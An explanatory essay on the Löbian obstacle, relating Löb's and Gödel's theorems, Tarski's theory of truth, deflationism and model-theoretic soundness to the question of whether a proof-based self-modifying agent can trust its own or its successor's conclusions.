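# Truth, provability and self-trust: the logic behind the Löbian obstacle

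## Agents that act only on what they can prove

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in mathematical logic about trust between reasoning systems. It concerns a program that takes an important action only after proving, from fixed axioms, that the action meets some standard. The program may also build others of the same kind or rewrite itself. Another program with the same axioms can rely on its conclusions without redoing its work only if it has the principle that whatever those axioms prove is true. Theorems of Kurt Gödel (1931) and Martin Löb (1955) show that a consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove this principle about itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-modifying machines in 2013, in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies the safety of advanced AI.

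They did not offer the model as a design for a real system. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post in which Yudkowsky announced the paper, describes the paper's content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and concedes that its problems may have no counterpart in realistic systems. One argument for studying the model anyway is a comparison with chess. Someone who could not explain how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power would have no hope of designing a player with limited power. The other is that formal proof was the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

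### The button and the report

Suppose a machine M controls a button and may press it only after proving from its own axioms that pressing is safe. M has an assistant, another machine with the same axioms and rules of reasoning, that searches for proofs. The assistant sends M a message saying it has proved that pressing is safe, but doesn't include the proof. Can M act on the message?

An engineer watching the two machines would say yes. She knows that the assistant works correctly and she trusts the axioms, so she concludes that whatever the assistant has proved is true. M can reproduce most of this. It can inspect the assistant's program and establish that the message appears only when a proof exists. That gives M the conclusion "there is a proof that pressing is safe". But the restriction calls for a different conclusion, "pressing is safe", and to get there M needs one more step:

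*If there is a proof from these axioms that pressing is safe, then pressing is safe.*

M may use this step only if it can prove it. Weaver (2013) describes almost exactly this situation in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. By Löb's theorem, if the axioms are consistent, M can prove the step only when it can also prove directly that pressing is safe, in which case it never needed the message. So M has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it has already established what the result will be.

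The difficulty arises even without the assistant. Weaver also considers a case in which M finds a short proof that its own axioms prove the button is safe to press, but the proof of safety itself is astronomically long. M still cannot press the button until it has produced that longer proof, which may take far more computation than it can perform.

The restriction could be loosened so that M may also press the button if it proves that a proof of safety exists. Weaver agrees that this deals with both cases, but it still leaves a gap. M might prove the sentence "either pressing is safe, or there is a proof that pressing is safe" without being able to prove either half. The looser rule would let M act on a proof of either half but not on a proof of the whole sentence, although the engineer can see that the whole sentence is just as good a reason to press. One could add that sentence to the list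 of permitted grounds as well, but somebody has to decide what belongs on the list, and the natural justification for everything on it is the step that M cannot prove.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. An intelligent component that is not fully trusted suggests an action, together with a proof that the action has at least as much expected value as a safe default, such as doing nothing. A simple checker examines the proof, and if the proof fails, the agent takes the default. This restriction means the designers need to trust only the checker and the axioms, however clever or strange the suggesting component is. Software for verified mathematics already works this way. Amin (2026) traces the pattern from an early system, LCF, to current tools such as Lean, in which an untrusted part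 produces evidence and a small trusted checker validates it.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky gives a further reason for a machine that modifies itself to require proof. Independent risks accumulate over repeated modifications. If each modification has an independent one per cent chance of causing disaster, the chance of getting through a hundred safely is about 37 per cent. Proofs from true axioms do not accumulate risk in this way, whereas a test on sample problems leaves some chance of error every time. The argument is strongest for changes to a program's code. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they consider it a natural one for reasoning about source code.

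### Formulas and proofs

The button case depends on what counts as a proof, and defining that requires a language with a strict grammar, usually a first-order language. For arithmetic, this language contains the symbol 0, the symbol S for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, and variables such as x and y. It also has the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and the quantifiers ∀ (for every) and ∃ (there is). "First-order" means that the variables range over the objects under discussion, here numbers, and not over sets or properties of those objects.

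A formula is any string of symbols that the grammar permits. The formula ∃y (x = y + y) expresses that x is even. It is neither true nor false until x has a value, and logicians say that x is free in it. Putting ∀x in front gives ∀x ∃y (x = y + y), which says, falsely, that every number is even. This formula has no free variables, and such formulas are called sentences.

Axioms are formulas that a proof may contain without further argument. Some are purely logical, such as the axiom that whatever holds of everything holds of any particular thing, and others concern the subject matter. Rules of inference produce new formulas from old ones. The most important is modus ponens, which lets us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ, where φ and ψ are any formulas. With suitable logical axioms, it can be the only rule. Weaver's system, for example, has a slightly generalised form of modus ponens as its only rule.

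A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The last line is a theorem. A theory, usually written T, is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything derivable from them by fixed rules. Logicians write T ⊢ φ, and say that "T proves φ", when a proof of φ from the axioms of T exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

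For the theories that matter here, a program can recognise an axiom and a correct use of a rule, so it can check any proposed proof in a finite number of steps. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing this test for proofs with a test for theorems, which systems of this strength usually lack. Given only a formula, a program can generate the theory's proofs one by one and stop when one ends in that formula, but if the formula has no proof, the search never stops. The attachment missing from the assistant's message matters because M has a routine for checking a proof but no general routine for checking the bare claim that one exists.

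### Peano arithmetic

The standard first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms, in words, are these:

- Zero is not the next number after any number.
- Different numbers have different next numbers.
- Adding zero to x gives x, and adding the next number after y to x gives the next number after x + y.
- Multiplying x by zero gives zero, and multiplying x by the next number after y gives x × y + x.
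- Induction: if a formula holds of zero, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of every number.

Induction consists of infinitely many axioms, one for each formula with a free variable. A program can still recognise them all because they have the same form.

In this language 1 is short for S(0) and 2 is short for S(S(0)), so "1 + 1 = 2" abbreviates S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)). A proof of it needs only the axioms for addition and some logic:

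| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x ∀y (x + S(y) = S(x + y)) | axiom for addition |
| 2 | S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) | line 1, with S(0) for x and 0 for y |
| 3 | ∀x (x + 0 = x) | axiom for addition |
| 4 | S(0) + 0 = S(0) | line 3, with S(0) for x |
| 5 | S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)) | line 4: equal numbers have equal next numbers |
| 6 | S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)) | lines 2 and 5: things equal to the same thing are equal |

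The table omits some of the logic. Line 5 follows by modus ponens from line 4 and a logical axiom about equality, S(0) + 0 = S(0) → S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)). A program can check the proof by comparing strings of symbols at each line, without using any information about what addition is.

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a much stronger theory than PA. It is about sets, but it can define the numbers and prove a translation of every theorem of PA. Adding the axiom of choice gives ZFC, which is enough to derive all ordinary mathematics. The agent in Fallenstein and Soares can use proofs in ZFC. In the button example, T can be any theory that contains PA and has the vocabulary to describe what the button does.

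### Using a sentence and mentioning it

In "Oslo is cold", the word Oslo refers to a city. In "'Oslo' has four letters", the quotation marks make a name for the word itself. Philosophers say the first sentence uses the word and the second mentions it. This difference is easy to lose when discussing formulas, so logicians use corner quotes, writing ⌜φ⌝ for the name of the formula φ. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 makes a claim about numbers, while ⌜1 + 1 = 2⌝ only names that formula. Arithmetic has names only for numbers, so in PA ⌜φ⌝ is the numeral for a number that encodes φ.

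Let SAFE be the sentence of T which expresses that pressing the button is safe. The step that M lacks now reads:

*If ⌜SAFE⌝ is provable in T, then SAFE.*

The left side mentions the sentence and the right side uses it. The line can't be shortened to ⌜SAFE⌝ → SAFE, because ⌜SAFE⌝ is a name, and the result would be as ungrammatical as "if Oslo, then it is cold". The assistant's message is about a string of symbols and the existence of a certain list ending in that string, while M's restriction is about the button.

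A related distinction is between the object language, which is the language under discussion, and the metalanguage, which is the language used to discuss it. In a textbook about PA, the formulas of arithmetic belong to the object language and the English around them belongs to the metalanguage. T ⊢ φ also belongs to the metalanguage, although it looks like a formula. But PA can describe its own formulas and proofs using their code numbers, so much of the metalanguage reappears inside the object language.

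The engineer argued in the metalanguage, speaking from outside T when she said that its theorems are true. Fallenstein and Soares justify their agent in the same way, arguing that anyone who believes T's theorems are true should expect the agent to do at least as well as its default. They then ask whether the agent can give that argument in T itself, about another agent with the same design. M is in this position when it reasons about its assistant.

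### Provable, consistent, true

Provability, consistency and truth are easy to confuse. Provability relates a sentence to a theory, so calling a sentence provable makes sense only if the axioms are specified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that a sentence with no proof in one theory always has a proof in another, trivially, because one can add the sentence as an axiom. Consistency is a property of a whole theory. A theory T is consistent if there is no sentence φ for which T proves both φ and ¬φ. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so its theorems carry no information. Roughly, a sentence is true if things are as it describes, so the truth of a sentence of arithmetic depends on the numbers and not on any choice of axioms.

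A consistent theory can prove a false claim about the natural numbers. One toy example has only three axioms: PA's two axioms for addition and S(S(0)) = 0. Lines 1 to 6 of the proof above still work in this theory, since they use only the addition axioms, and one more line gives S(0) + S(0) = 0. The theory therefore proves that 1 + 1 = 0, which is false for the natural numbers. But the theory is consistent, because all its axioms hold on a clock with two hours, and no contradiction can hold there.

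A statement can also be true without being provable from a given set of axioms. For example, the two axioms for addition alone cannot prove that 1 differs from 0, because they would also hold in a world whose only number was 0, with 0 as its own next number. Adding an axiom fixes this. But Gödel discovered that for PA and every consistent theory extending it, no list of further axioms that a program could produce will supply all the missing truths.

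One might hope to help M with the button by telling it that T is consistent. M could then infer from the assistant's message that T does not also prove ¬SAFE. That is some reassurance, but it does not establish that SAFE is true. The clock theory does not prove 1 + 1 ≠ 0 either, yet 1 + 1 ≠ 0 is true. The engineer relied on soundness, the property of a theory whose theorems are all true. She accepts T's axioms as true, and correct deduction in first-order logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* sets out. But her argument applies the word "true" to every sentence of T's language at once, and M could repeat it unchanged only if T's own language had an equivalent word.

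## Truth as agreement with the facts, and Tarski's definition

When the engineer says that T's theorems are true, she means, for example, that if T proves SAFE, then the button really is safe to press. The idea behind this is the correspondence theory of truth, which holds that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* distinguishes a narrow version, on which truth is correspondence to a fact, from a broad family of views on which truth is a relation to some part of reality. People often trace the idea to Aristotle, who held that we speak truly when we affirm something that is so or deny something that is not so. Bertrand Russell gave the narrow version in 1912, when he wrote that a belief is true when a fact corresponds to it and false when none does.

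It is hard to say what a fact is. "There are no hobbits" is true, but *Truth, correspondence theory of* (Rasmussen, 2018) notes that it is unclear how a truth about what is not real could correspond to something that is. To solve this, some philosophers accept negative facts, treating the absence of hobbits as part of the world. Older versions of the theory avoided facts and compared a sentence's predicate with the object its subject names. This works for "Theaetetus sits" but does not cover "if" and "or" sentences, which need not have a subject and a predicate.

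The relation of correspondence is no clearer. A sentence is a string of marks and looks nothing like snow or a button. Philosophers have called the relation copying, picturing, agreement and representation, among other things, but each of these words also needs explaining. Rasmussen also reports the worry that if truth requires correspondence, nobody can know whether anything is true, because comparing a belief with a fact seems only to lead to another belief.

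### Tarski's two demands

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski made the idea of truth as agreement with the facts exact without saying what facts are. He published his work in a Polish book in 1933, which reached more readers in German in 1935, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*. His *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944) gives a popular account. Tarski thought that phrases such as "agreement with reality" were too imprecise to serve as definitions, so he asked what a good definition would have to achieve. He required it to be formally correct and materially adequate.

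To be formally correct, the definition must be written in a language with an exact grammar and follow the usual rules for definitions. Tarski also wanted it to contain no unexplained word about the relation between language and the world, such as "refers" or "true" itself. Since the same string of symbols can be true in one language and false or meaningless in another, he defined truth for one object language at a time. The definition is written in a metalanguage that contains both a name and a translation for each sentence of the object language.

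Material adequacy is a test of whether the definition captures the notion we started with. Tarski's example has become famous:

*"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.*

Logicians call an equivalence of this form, with a sentence mentioned on the left and used on the right, a T-sentence. The T stands for truth, not for the theory T. Tarski's Convention T requires a definition of truth to imply the T-sentence for every sentence of the object language.

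T-sentences look empty because English is serving as both object language and metalanguage. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white" is informative to someone who knows no German. Tarski made a similar point by naming the English sentence through its spelling, as the sentence of three words whose first word consists of the 19th, 14th, 15th and 23rd letters of the alphabet, and so on. Code numbers do the same job in arithmetic. If True is a predicate that applies to code numbers, and ↔ is short for "if and only if", then a T-sentence of arithmetic is

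True(⌜1 + 1 = 2⌝) ↔ 1 + 1 = 2.

The left side attributes a property to one large number, and the right side is about 1 and 2.

Convention T rules out many proposed definitions of truth. Suppose someone proposes that "true" means "provable from PA's two axioms for addition". The definition would then have to imply that "1 ≠ 0" is provable from those axioms if and only if 1 ≠ 0. But 1 differs from 0 and the two axioms don't prove it, so the proposal fails. Convention T also settles which sentences count as true. Any two definitions that pass the test agree on this, because under each of them a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says.

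### From a list to a definition

For a language with only two sentences, the T-sentences would provide a definition immediately. If the sentences were "snow is white" and "grass is green", we could define:

*x is true if and only if either x is "snow is white" and snow is white, or x is "grass is green" and grass is green.*

Tarski called each T-sentence a partial definition of truth, and said that the general definition has to be, "in a certain sense", the conjunction of all of them. Arithmetic has infinitely many sentences, so no one can write that conjunction down, and the pattern "X is true if and only if p" is only a template for T-sentences.

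The formula "for every p, 'p' is true if and only if p" fails as a definition of truth if quotation marks are read in the usual way, because 'p' then names the letter p and not the sentence that p stands for. A special quantifier could reach inside the quotation marks, so that the formula means roughly that every way of putting a sentence in place of p gives a truth. But the lecture notes *Tarski's theory of truth* raise the question whether such a quantifier already presupposes facts about truth, in which case it can't be used to define truth.

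Tarski's solution was recursion. The definition first deals with the simplest expressions and then explains how each way of building a longer expression affects the result. The method is easiest to see in the part of arithmetic without variables, where the sentences are equations and whatever ¬ and ∧ make from them. Let t and u be any terms, such as S(0) + S(0). Then:

- 0 stands for zero, and S(t) stands for the next number after the one that t stands for.
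- t + u stands for the sum of the numbers that t and u stand for, and t × u stands for their product.
- t = u is true if and only if t and u stand for the same number.
- ¬φ is true if and only if φ is not true.
- φ ∧ ψ is true if and only if φ is true and ψ is true.

These five clauses imply infinitely many T-sentences. For example, by the clause for ¬, "¬(S(0) = 0)" is true if and only if "S(0) = 0" is not true. By the clause for equations, this holds if and only if S(0) and 0 stand for different numbers. By the first clause, S(0) stands for one and 0 stands for zero. So "¬(S(0) = 0)" is true if and only if one is not zero, which is its T-sentence.

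Quantifiers complicate the recursive definition of truth. Removing ∀x from ∀x ∃y (x = y + y) leaves ∃y (x = y + y), in which x is free, so the recursion has no shorter sentence to start from. Tarski therefore defined satisfaction, a relation between formulas and the objects their free variables stand for, and obtained truth as a special case.

### Whether the definition explains truth

Tarski was sure that his account fitted what Aristotle meant, but less sure that it fitted later descriptions of truth as correspondence, which he found very vague. He also thought his account was close to ordinary usage. In a survey he had heard about, only 15 per cent of people agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, while 90 per cent agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. The survey supports him less than it seems to, because people who reject every correspondence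 theory can also accept the statement about snow.

Tarski didn't claim to have settled any dispute about realism. His definition implies only that whoever asserts that snow is white must also be ready to assert that "snow is white" is true, which an idealist can accept as easily as a realist. It doesn't specify when anyone is entitled to assert that snow is white. Tarski answered the complaint that he had missed the essence of truth by saying that he had never understood what the essence of a concept was.

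Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, made the complaint more precise. The clauses for ¬ and ∧ explain how the truth of a long sentence depends on its parts, but for single words the definition has only a list. For German, it would include "'Deutschland' denotes Germany" and "'Frankreich' denotes France", with one entry per name. The entries are correct, but they don't explain how a German speaker's use of "Deutschland" comes to be about Germany.

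Field compared this with valence, the number chemists assign to an element to represent how it combines with others. A late nineteenth-century chemist could have "defined" valence by listing every element with its number (potassium +1, sulphur −2, and so on). The list would have been accurate, but it would not have connected valence with physics. That connection came early in the twentieth century, with the discovery of the features of atoms that determine valence. Field remarked that if lists were good enough, one could show that witchcraft is compatible with physics by listing every witch with her victims.

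Field criticized Tarski's suggestion that a definition free of unexplained semantic words would make truth compatible with physicalism, the doctrine that all facts are explicable in terms of physical facts. Field thought that Tarski had reduced truth to reference and left reference unexplained. He hoped for a causal theory like the one Saul Kripke was then developing, on which "Cicero" refers to Cicero partly because a chain of speakers passed the name down from people who knew him. Field still considered the reduction important. It works better without the lists, since it still applies when new names are invented and can handle a name like "John" that different speakers use for different people.

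Field anticipated a reply in the spirit of the philosopher W. V. Quine, that T-sentences already make "true" perfectly clear, that similar equivalences do the same for "denotes", and that anyone who wants more is trying to connect language to reality from outside all our theories. Field answered that the demand for more comes from within science. "Gene" was also clear and useful before anyone could explain genes chemically, but its clarity did not show that genes were physical. Another reply, based on history, is that Field reads a later kind of physicalism back into the 1930s, and that Tarski did advance the programme he himself had in mind.

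The objection makes little difference to arithmetic. PA has only the symbols 0, S, + and × to interpret, and logicians stipulate what they stand for, so a short list is complete. Field agreed that removing semantic words from the definition doesn't help mathematical work on models, which needs only an account of how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts. His objection matters more for SAFE, a sentence about a physical button. If M's designers have to explain how symbols in its memory come to refer to that button, they will need more than Tarski's definition.

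### Deflationism

Deflationists deny that truth has a hidden nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Deflationary Theory of Truth*, they hold that to assert that a statement is true is just to assert the statement. Quine called the truth predicate "a device for disquotation", because adding "is true" to the quoted sentence "Snow is white" cancels the quotation marks and returns us to talking about snow. For deflationists, the T-sentences are all there is to truth. Field later became a deflationist, and *The Deflationary Theory of Truth* names him and Paul Horwich as perhaps the view's most vociferous contemporary defenders.

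Even if "true" only cancels quotation marks, we can't always do without the word, as Tarski had already explained. We cannot remove it from "the first sentence written by Plato is true", because we do not know which sentence that was. Nor can we remove it in this way from "all consequences of true sentences are true", which covers infinitely many sentences. Deflationists can accept both examples and say that the purpose of the word is to let us endorse sentences that we cannot repeat one by one.

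PhilPapers' *Deflationism about truth* lists two other objections. First, critics ask why people value truth over falsehood if truth is as insubstantial as deflationists claim. A deflationist can answer case by case. A traveller wants to believe that the bridge is safe only if it is safe, and people can want the same for each of their other beliefs without wanting some further thing called truth. The second objection is more technical. Accepting every T-sentence leads to paradox, as the liar sentence shows, so a deflationist has to say which ones to accept.

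Horwich (1998) acknowledges in *Truth* that his version of deflationism requires a separate theory of meaning, in which words get their meaning from their use. Field's question of how "Deutschland" comes to be about Germany therefore remains, but a deflationist treats it as a question about meaning.

### Beliefs as a map

Yudkowsky used correspondence to prepare readers for a series on open problems in AI safety. His essay *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012) begins with an experiment in child psychology. A child watches Sally hide a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When asked where Sally will look for it, children under about four say the box. They track where the marble is, but don't separately track where Sally believes it is. Older children track both and say the basket. Yudkowsky compares beliefs to a map and reality to the territory. Sally's map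 shows the marble in the basket, although in the territory it is in the box.

He accepts that every comparison between a belief and reality happens in someone's head. He answers the worry about knowledge by arguing that beliefs determine what a person predicts, but reality determines what happens, so the prediction can be wrong. Light reflected from an untied shoelace enters the eye and changes what the brain records, even if the person expected the lace to be tied. This answer works for shoelaces but doesn't carry over directly to arithmetic, because numbers don't reflect light.

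Yudkowsky then asks whether an isolated AI would need a concept of truth. He imagines an AI that is 98 per cent confident it is a clear day, in which case it expects its sensor to detect blue. Someone ships the AI's computer to another continent, where the sensor detects the purple-black of night. The AI concludes that its memory recorded "day" when it was night, and corrects the memory. It also knows that writing "night" into memory will not darken the sky. For this AI, "I believe φ" and "φ" are different claims with different consequences, and it can handle each particular case without the word "true".

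However, the AI would need a concept of truth to express generalisations, such as that accurate maps of any city tend to get travellers to the airport on time, or that drawing an accurate map requires looking at the streets. An agent needs such claims to improve its own methods of reasoning. Similarly, M can state both "⌜SAFE⌝ is provable in T" and SAFE without the word "true", but to endorse the assistant's method as a whole, it would need the general claim that whatever the method proves is true.

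A commenter on the essay objected that it treated Tarski's T-sentences as a definition of truth and identified them with the correspondence theory. T-sentences are a test that supporters of most theories of truth, including deflationists, say their theories pass. Yudkowsky accepted the point about definition and changed "defined" to "described". His distinction between map and territory still holds, since it requires only that a belief can fail to match what it is about.

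### What the T-sentences can prove

Suppose we add a new predicate True to PA and adopt as axioms the T-sentences for all sentences of PA's original language. If PA is consistent, the enlarged theory does not prove that every theorem of PA is true.

A proof has finitely many lines, so it can use only finitely many T-sentences, say those for φ₁, …, φₙ. For these sentences, a finite list like the one for snow and grass will do. Throughout the proof, replace True(x) by

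(x = ⌜φ₁⌝ ∧ φ₁) ∨ … ∨ (x = ⌜φₙ⌝ ∧ φₙ).

Every T-sentence in the proof then becomes a sentence that PA can already prove, and the other steps still work. If the original proof ended in "every theorem of PA is true", PA would now prove that every theorem of PA is one of φ₁, …, φₙ. But PA has infinitely many theorems, so at least one is not on the list, and PA can refute the claim by proving that this sentence is a theorem. So PA would be inconsistent.

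The T-sentences prove, for each sentence separately, that either it or its negation is true. The same argument shows that they do not prove the general law that this holds for every sentence. A deflationist who wants such laws has to add something to the T-sentences, for example the clauses of Tarski's recursive definition, adopted as general axioms. One such clause is that the negation of any sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true. Tarski saw nothing essentially wrong with using axioms for truth in place of a definition.

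With these axioms, and with True allowed in induction, the larger theory can carry out the engineer's argument for PA, line by line through any proof. It therefore proves that PA is sound, but not that the larger theory itself is sound.

The proof that a language cannot define its own truth needs only one T-sentence, the one for the liar sentence, to produce the contradiction. Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem concern only what a theory proves, so they need no notion of truth. The step that M lacks, "if ⌜SAFE⌝ is provable in T, then SAFE", does not contain the word "true" either, because the T-sentence for SAFE lets us replace "⌜SAFE⌝ is true" with SAFE. The soundness schema consists of one such step for each sentence of T. A truth predicate is required only to say in a single statement that everything T proves is true. Proving that the rules of logic preserve truth also requires the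 recursive clauses, including those for formulas with free variables.

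## Truth in a model, entailment and soundness

Tarski's definition of truth for sentences with quantifiers uses satisfaction, which relates a formula to a choice of values for its free variables. For example, x = 6, y = 3 satisfies x = y + y, but x = 5, y = 3 does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions* explains that satisfaction suits a recursive definition because we can work out which choices satisfy a long formula from which choices satisfy its immediate parts.

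Tarski's 1933 work on truth dealt almost entirely with languages whose symbols already had fixed meanings. Logicians now use a definition of truth based on one he and Robert Vaught published in 1956, in which the same symbols can have different meanings in different structures. This suits mathematics, where + stands for one operation on whole numbers and another on the hours of a clock.

### Structures and satisfaction

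A structure for the language of arithmetic consists of a non-empty collection of objects, called its domain, and a meaning for each of the symbols 0, S, + and ×. The symbol 0 stands for an object in the domain, S for a function from objects to objects, and + and × for functions from pairs of objects to objects. The quantifiers "for every" and "there is" range over the domain. The standard model, N, has the natural numbers as its domain and gives the symbols their ordinary meanings. The structure Z has the integers …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … as its domain and also gives the symbols their ordinary meanings, so S(x) is x + 1 in both structures.

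An assignment s gives each variable an object from the domain. Given a structure and an assignment, every term stands for an object. For example, S(x) stands for whatever the function for S yields when applied to the object that s gives to x. The definition of satisfaction then has a clause for each way of building a formula:

- s satisfies t = u if and only if t and u stand for the same object.
- s satisfies ¬φ if and only if s does not satisfy φ.
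- s satisfies φ ∧ ψ if and only if s satisfies φ and s satisfies ψ.
- s satisfies ∀x φ if and only if φ is satisfied by s and by every assignment that differs from s only in what it gives to x.

In the last clause, x ranges over the whole domain while the other variables keep their values. The remaining signs need no clauses of their own, because φ → ψ can abbreviate ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ) and ∃x φ can abbreviate ¬∀x ¬φ. So s satisfies φ → ψ exactly when either s does not satisfy φ or s satisfies ψ, and s satisfies ∃x φ exactly when φ holds for some value of x.

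Whether an assignment satisfies a formula depends only on the values it gives to the formula's free variables. A sentence has no free variables, so either every assignment satisfies it or none does. The sentence is true in the structure if every assignment satisfies it, and false if none does. The notation A ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the structure A.

These clauses explain satisfaction for a formula in terms of satisfaction for shorter formulas, so they do not yet give a definition that could replace the word "satisfies". To get one, we call a relation between assignments and formulas a satisfaction relation if it obeys all the clauses. Each structure provably has exactly one, so we can define "s satisfies φ" as "some satisfaction relation holds between s and φ". This definition contains no unexplained semantic word, as Tarski required. But it quantifies over relations containing infinitely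 many pairs, while the variables of PA range only over numbers.

### One sentence in two structures

The sentence ∀x ∃y (S(y) = x) states that every number has a predecessor. In Z, the clauses give its truth value as follows:

1. The sentence is true if, whichever integer n we give to x, the resulting assignment satisfies ∃y (S(y) = x).
2. That assignment satisfies ∃y (S(y) = x) if we can give y some integer m so that S(y) = x holds.
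3. With these values, S(y) stands for m + 1 and x stands for n, so we need m + 1 = n.
4. The integer n − 1 will do for m, whatever n is. The sentence is therefore true in Z.

The same reasoning applies in N up to the third step, with natural numbers in place of integers. But if n is 0, m would have to be −1, which is not in the domain. No assignment that gives x the value 0 satisfies ∃y (S(y) = x), so the sentence is false in N.

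### Models and entailment

A structure is a model of a theory if all the theory's axioms are true in it. N is a model of PA, but Z is not, because PA has the axiom that zero is not the next number after any number, and in Z it is the next number after −1. The two-hour clock, where S takes each hour to the other, is a model of the toy theory that proves 1 + 1 = 0. N is not a model of that theory, because S(S(0)) = 0 is false in N.

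A theory T entails a sentence φ, written T ⊨ φ, if φ is true in every model of T. A single model of T in which φ is false is enough to refute the entailment. For example, the structure whose only number is 0 shows that PA's two axioms for addition do not entail 1 ≠ 0. To establish an entailment directly, we would have to check every model of T, including infinite ones, which we can't do one by one.

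Entailment is meant to capture the ordinary idea that a conclusion follows from some premises if the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. Philosophers still debate whether it does so correctly, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence*. Entailment differs from provability, since its definition doesn't mention proofs or rules.

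### Two meanings of "sound"

Logicians apply the word "sound" both to rules of inference and to theories. A system of rules is sound if it preserves truth in every structure, so that T ⊨ φ whenever T ⊢ φ. A theory of arithmetic is sound if all its theorems are true in N. The clock theory uses the same sound rules as PA, but it is not a sound theory, because one of its axioms is false in N.

Some rules preserve truth only under restrictions. In the system in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on classical logic, we may infer that everything has a property once we have shown that an object c has it, but only if no premise mentions c. Mathematicians reason this way when they begin a proof with "let n be any number". Without the restriction, we could infer from the premise "Socrates is bald" that everyone is bald.

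### Why true axioms give only true theorems

Take any proof in PA, in a system whose only rule is modus ponens. We want to show that in N every assignment satisfies every line of it. The argument is an induction on the number of the line. Suppose the claim holds for all lines before line k. There are three cases:

- Line k is a logical axiom, such as ∀x φ(x) → φ(0). The clauses for satisfaction show that every assignment in every structure satisfies it.
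- Line k is an axiom of PA. Then it is true in N, because N is a model of PA.
- Line k is a formula ψ that follows by modus ponens from earlier lines φ and φ → ψ. Take any assignment s. By supposition, s satisfies both earlier lines. Since s satisfies φ → ψ, it either fails to satisfy φ or satisfies ψ. It does satisfy φ, so it satisfies ψ.

The claim therefore holds for every line, including the last, so every theorem of PA is true in N. A system with more rules needs one more case for each additional rule. Heck points out in *Consistency and the Theory of Truth* that the consistency of PA follows at once. The sentence 0 = 1 is false in N, so PA does not prove it, whereas an inconsistent theory would prove every sentence.

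The second case relies on the truth of PA's axioms, which must itself be argued for. Most of them are familiar facts about adding and multiplying. For induction, suppose that a formula holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, but fails of some natural number. Let k be the least number of which it fails. Since k isn't 0, it equals m + 1 for some m. The formula holds of m, because m is less than k, so it also holds of m + 1. But m + 1 is k, of which the formula fails, and this is a contradiction.

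This argument assumes that if a formula fails for some natural numbers, there is a least number for which it fails. That assumption is itself a form of induction, so the argument will not convince someone who doubts induction. The soundness argument is useful to someone who already accepts PA's axioms, since it extends that acceptance to all the theorems at once.

### What the argument would require of an agent

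The engineer used this argument when she trusted the assistant's message, and M would like to carry it out about its own theory T. To do so, M would need:

- a truth predicate that applies to every sentence of T's language, and a corresponding notion of satisfaction for formulas with free variables;
- induction over the lines of a proof, for claims that contain the truth predicate;
- the general claim that all of T's axioms are true.

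Tarski proved that T's language cannot define its own truth predicate. If M's designers add one as a new symbol, M still doesn't automatically get induction for formulas that contain it. PA has an induction axiom for each formula of its own language, but "the first k lines of this proof are all true" is not one of those formulas because it uses the new symbol. Heck notes that if we add Tarski's clauses for truth to PA and leave induction as it was, the larger theory proves no new sentences of arithmetic, so it doesn't prove that PA is consistent.

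Using the axioms of PA does not commit M to the general claim that they are all true. M uses an axiom by writing it down as a line of a proof, which commits M only to that sentence. The T-sentences would not give M the general claim either, because PA has infinitely many axioms. To prove it, M would have to repeat the argument about the least number, which again requires induction for claims about truth.

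### Gödel's completeness theorem

Because the rules are sound, a theory entails every sentence it proves. Gödel proved the converse for first-order logic in his 1929 doctoral dissertation and published it in 1930. His completeness theorem states that if T ⊨ φ, then T ⊢ φ. So if a sentence is true in all models of a theory, it has a finite proof from the theory, however many models there are and however large they are.

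The theorem is equivalent to the claim that every consistent set of sentences has a model. To derive the theorem from this claim, suppose T does not prove φ. Then T together with ¬φ is consistent, because if it led to a contradiction, T would prove φ. So T together with ¬φ has a model. This is a model of T in which φ is false, so T does not entail φ.

Leon Henkin later found a simpler proof, which builds the model out of the language itself. It starts from a consistent theory and proceeds in stages:

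1. Add infinitely many new names to the language. For each formula φ(x), add an axiom stating that if φ holds of anything, it holds of the object with a certain new name.
2. Go through all the sentences of the enlarged language in a list, and add each one that is consistent with what is already there. The resulting set contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation.
3. Take the new names as the objects of the domain, counting two names as one object if the set contains an equation between them. Use the other equations in the set to interpret 0, S, + and ×.

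Induction on sentence length then shows that a sentence is true in this structure exactly when it is in the set. The proof guarantees that a model exists but gives no general way to compute one, because no program can always tell, in the second stage, whether adding a sentence would lead to a contradiction.

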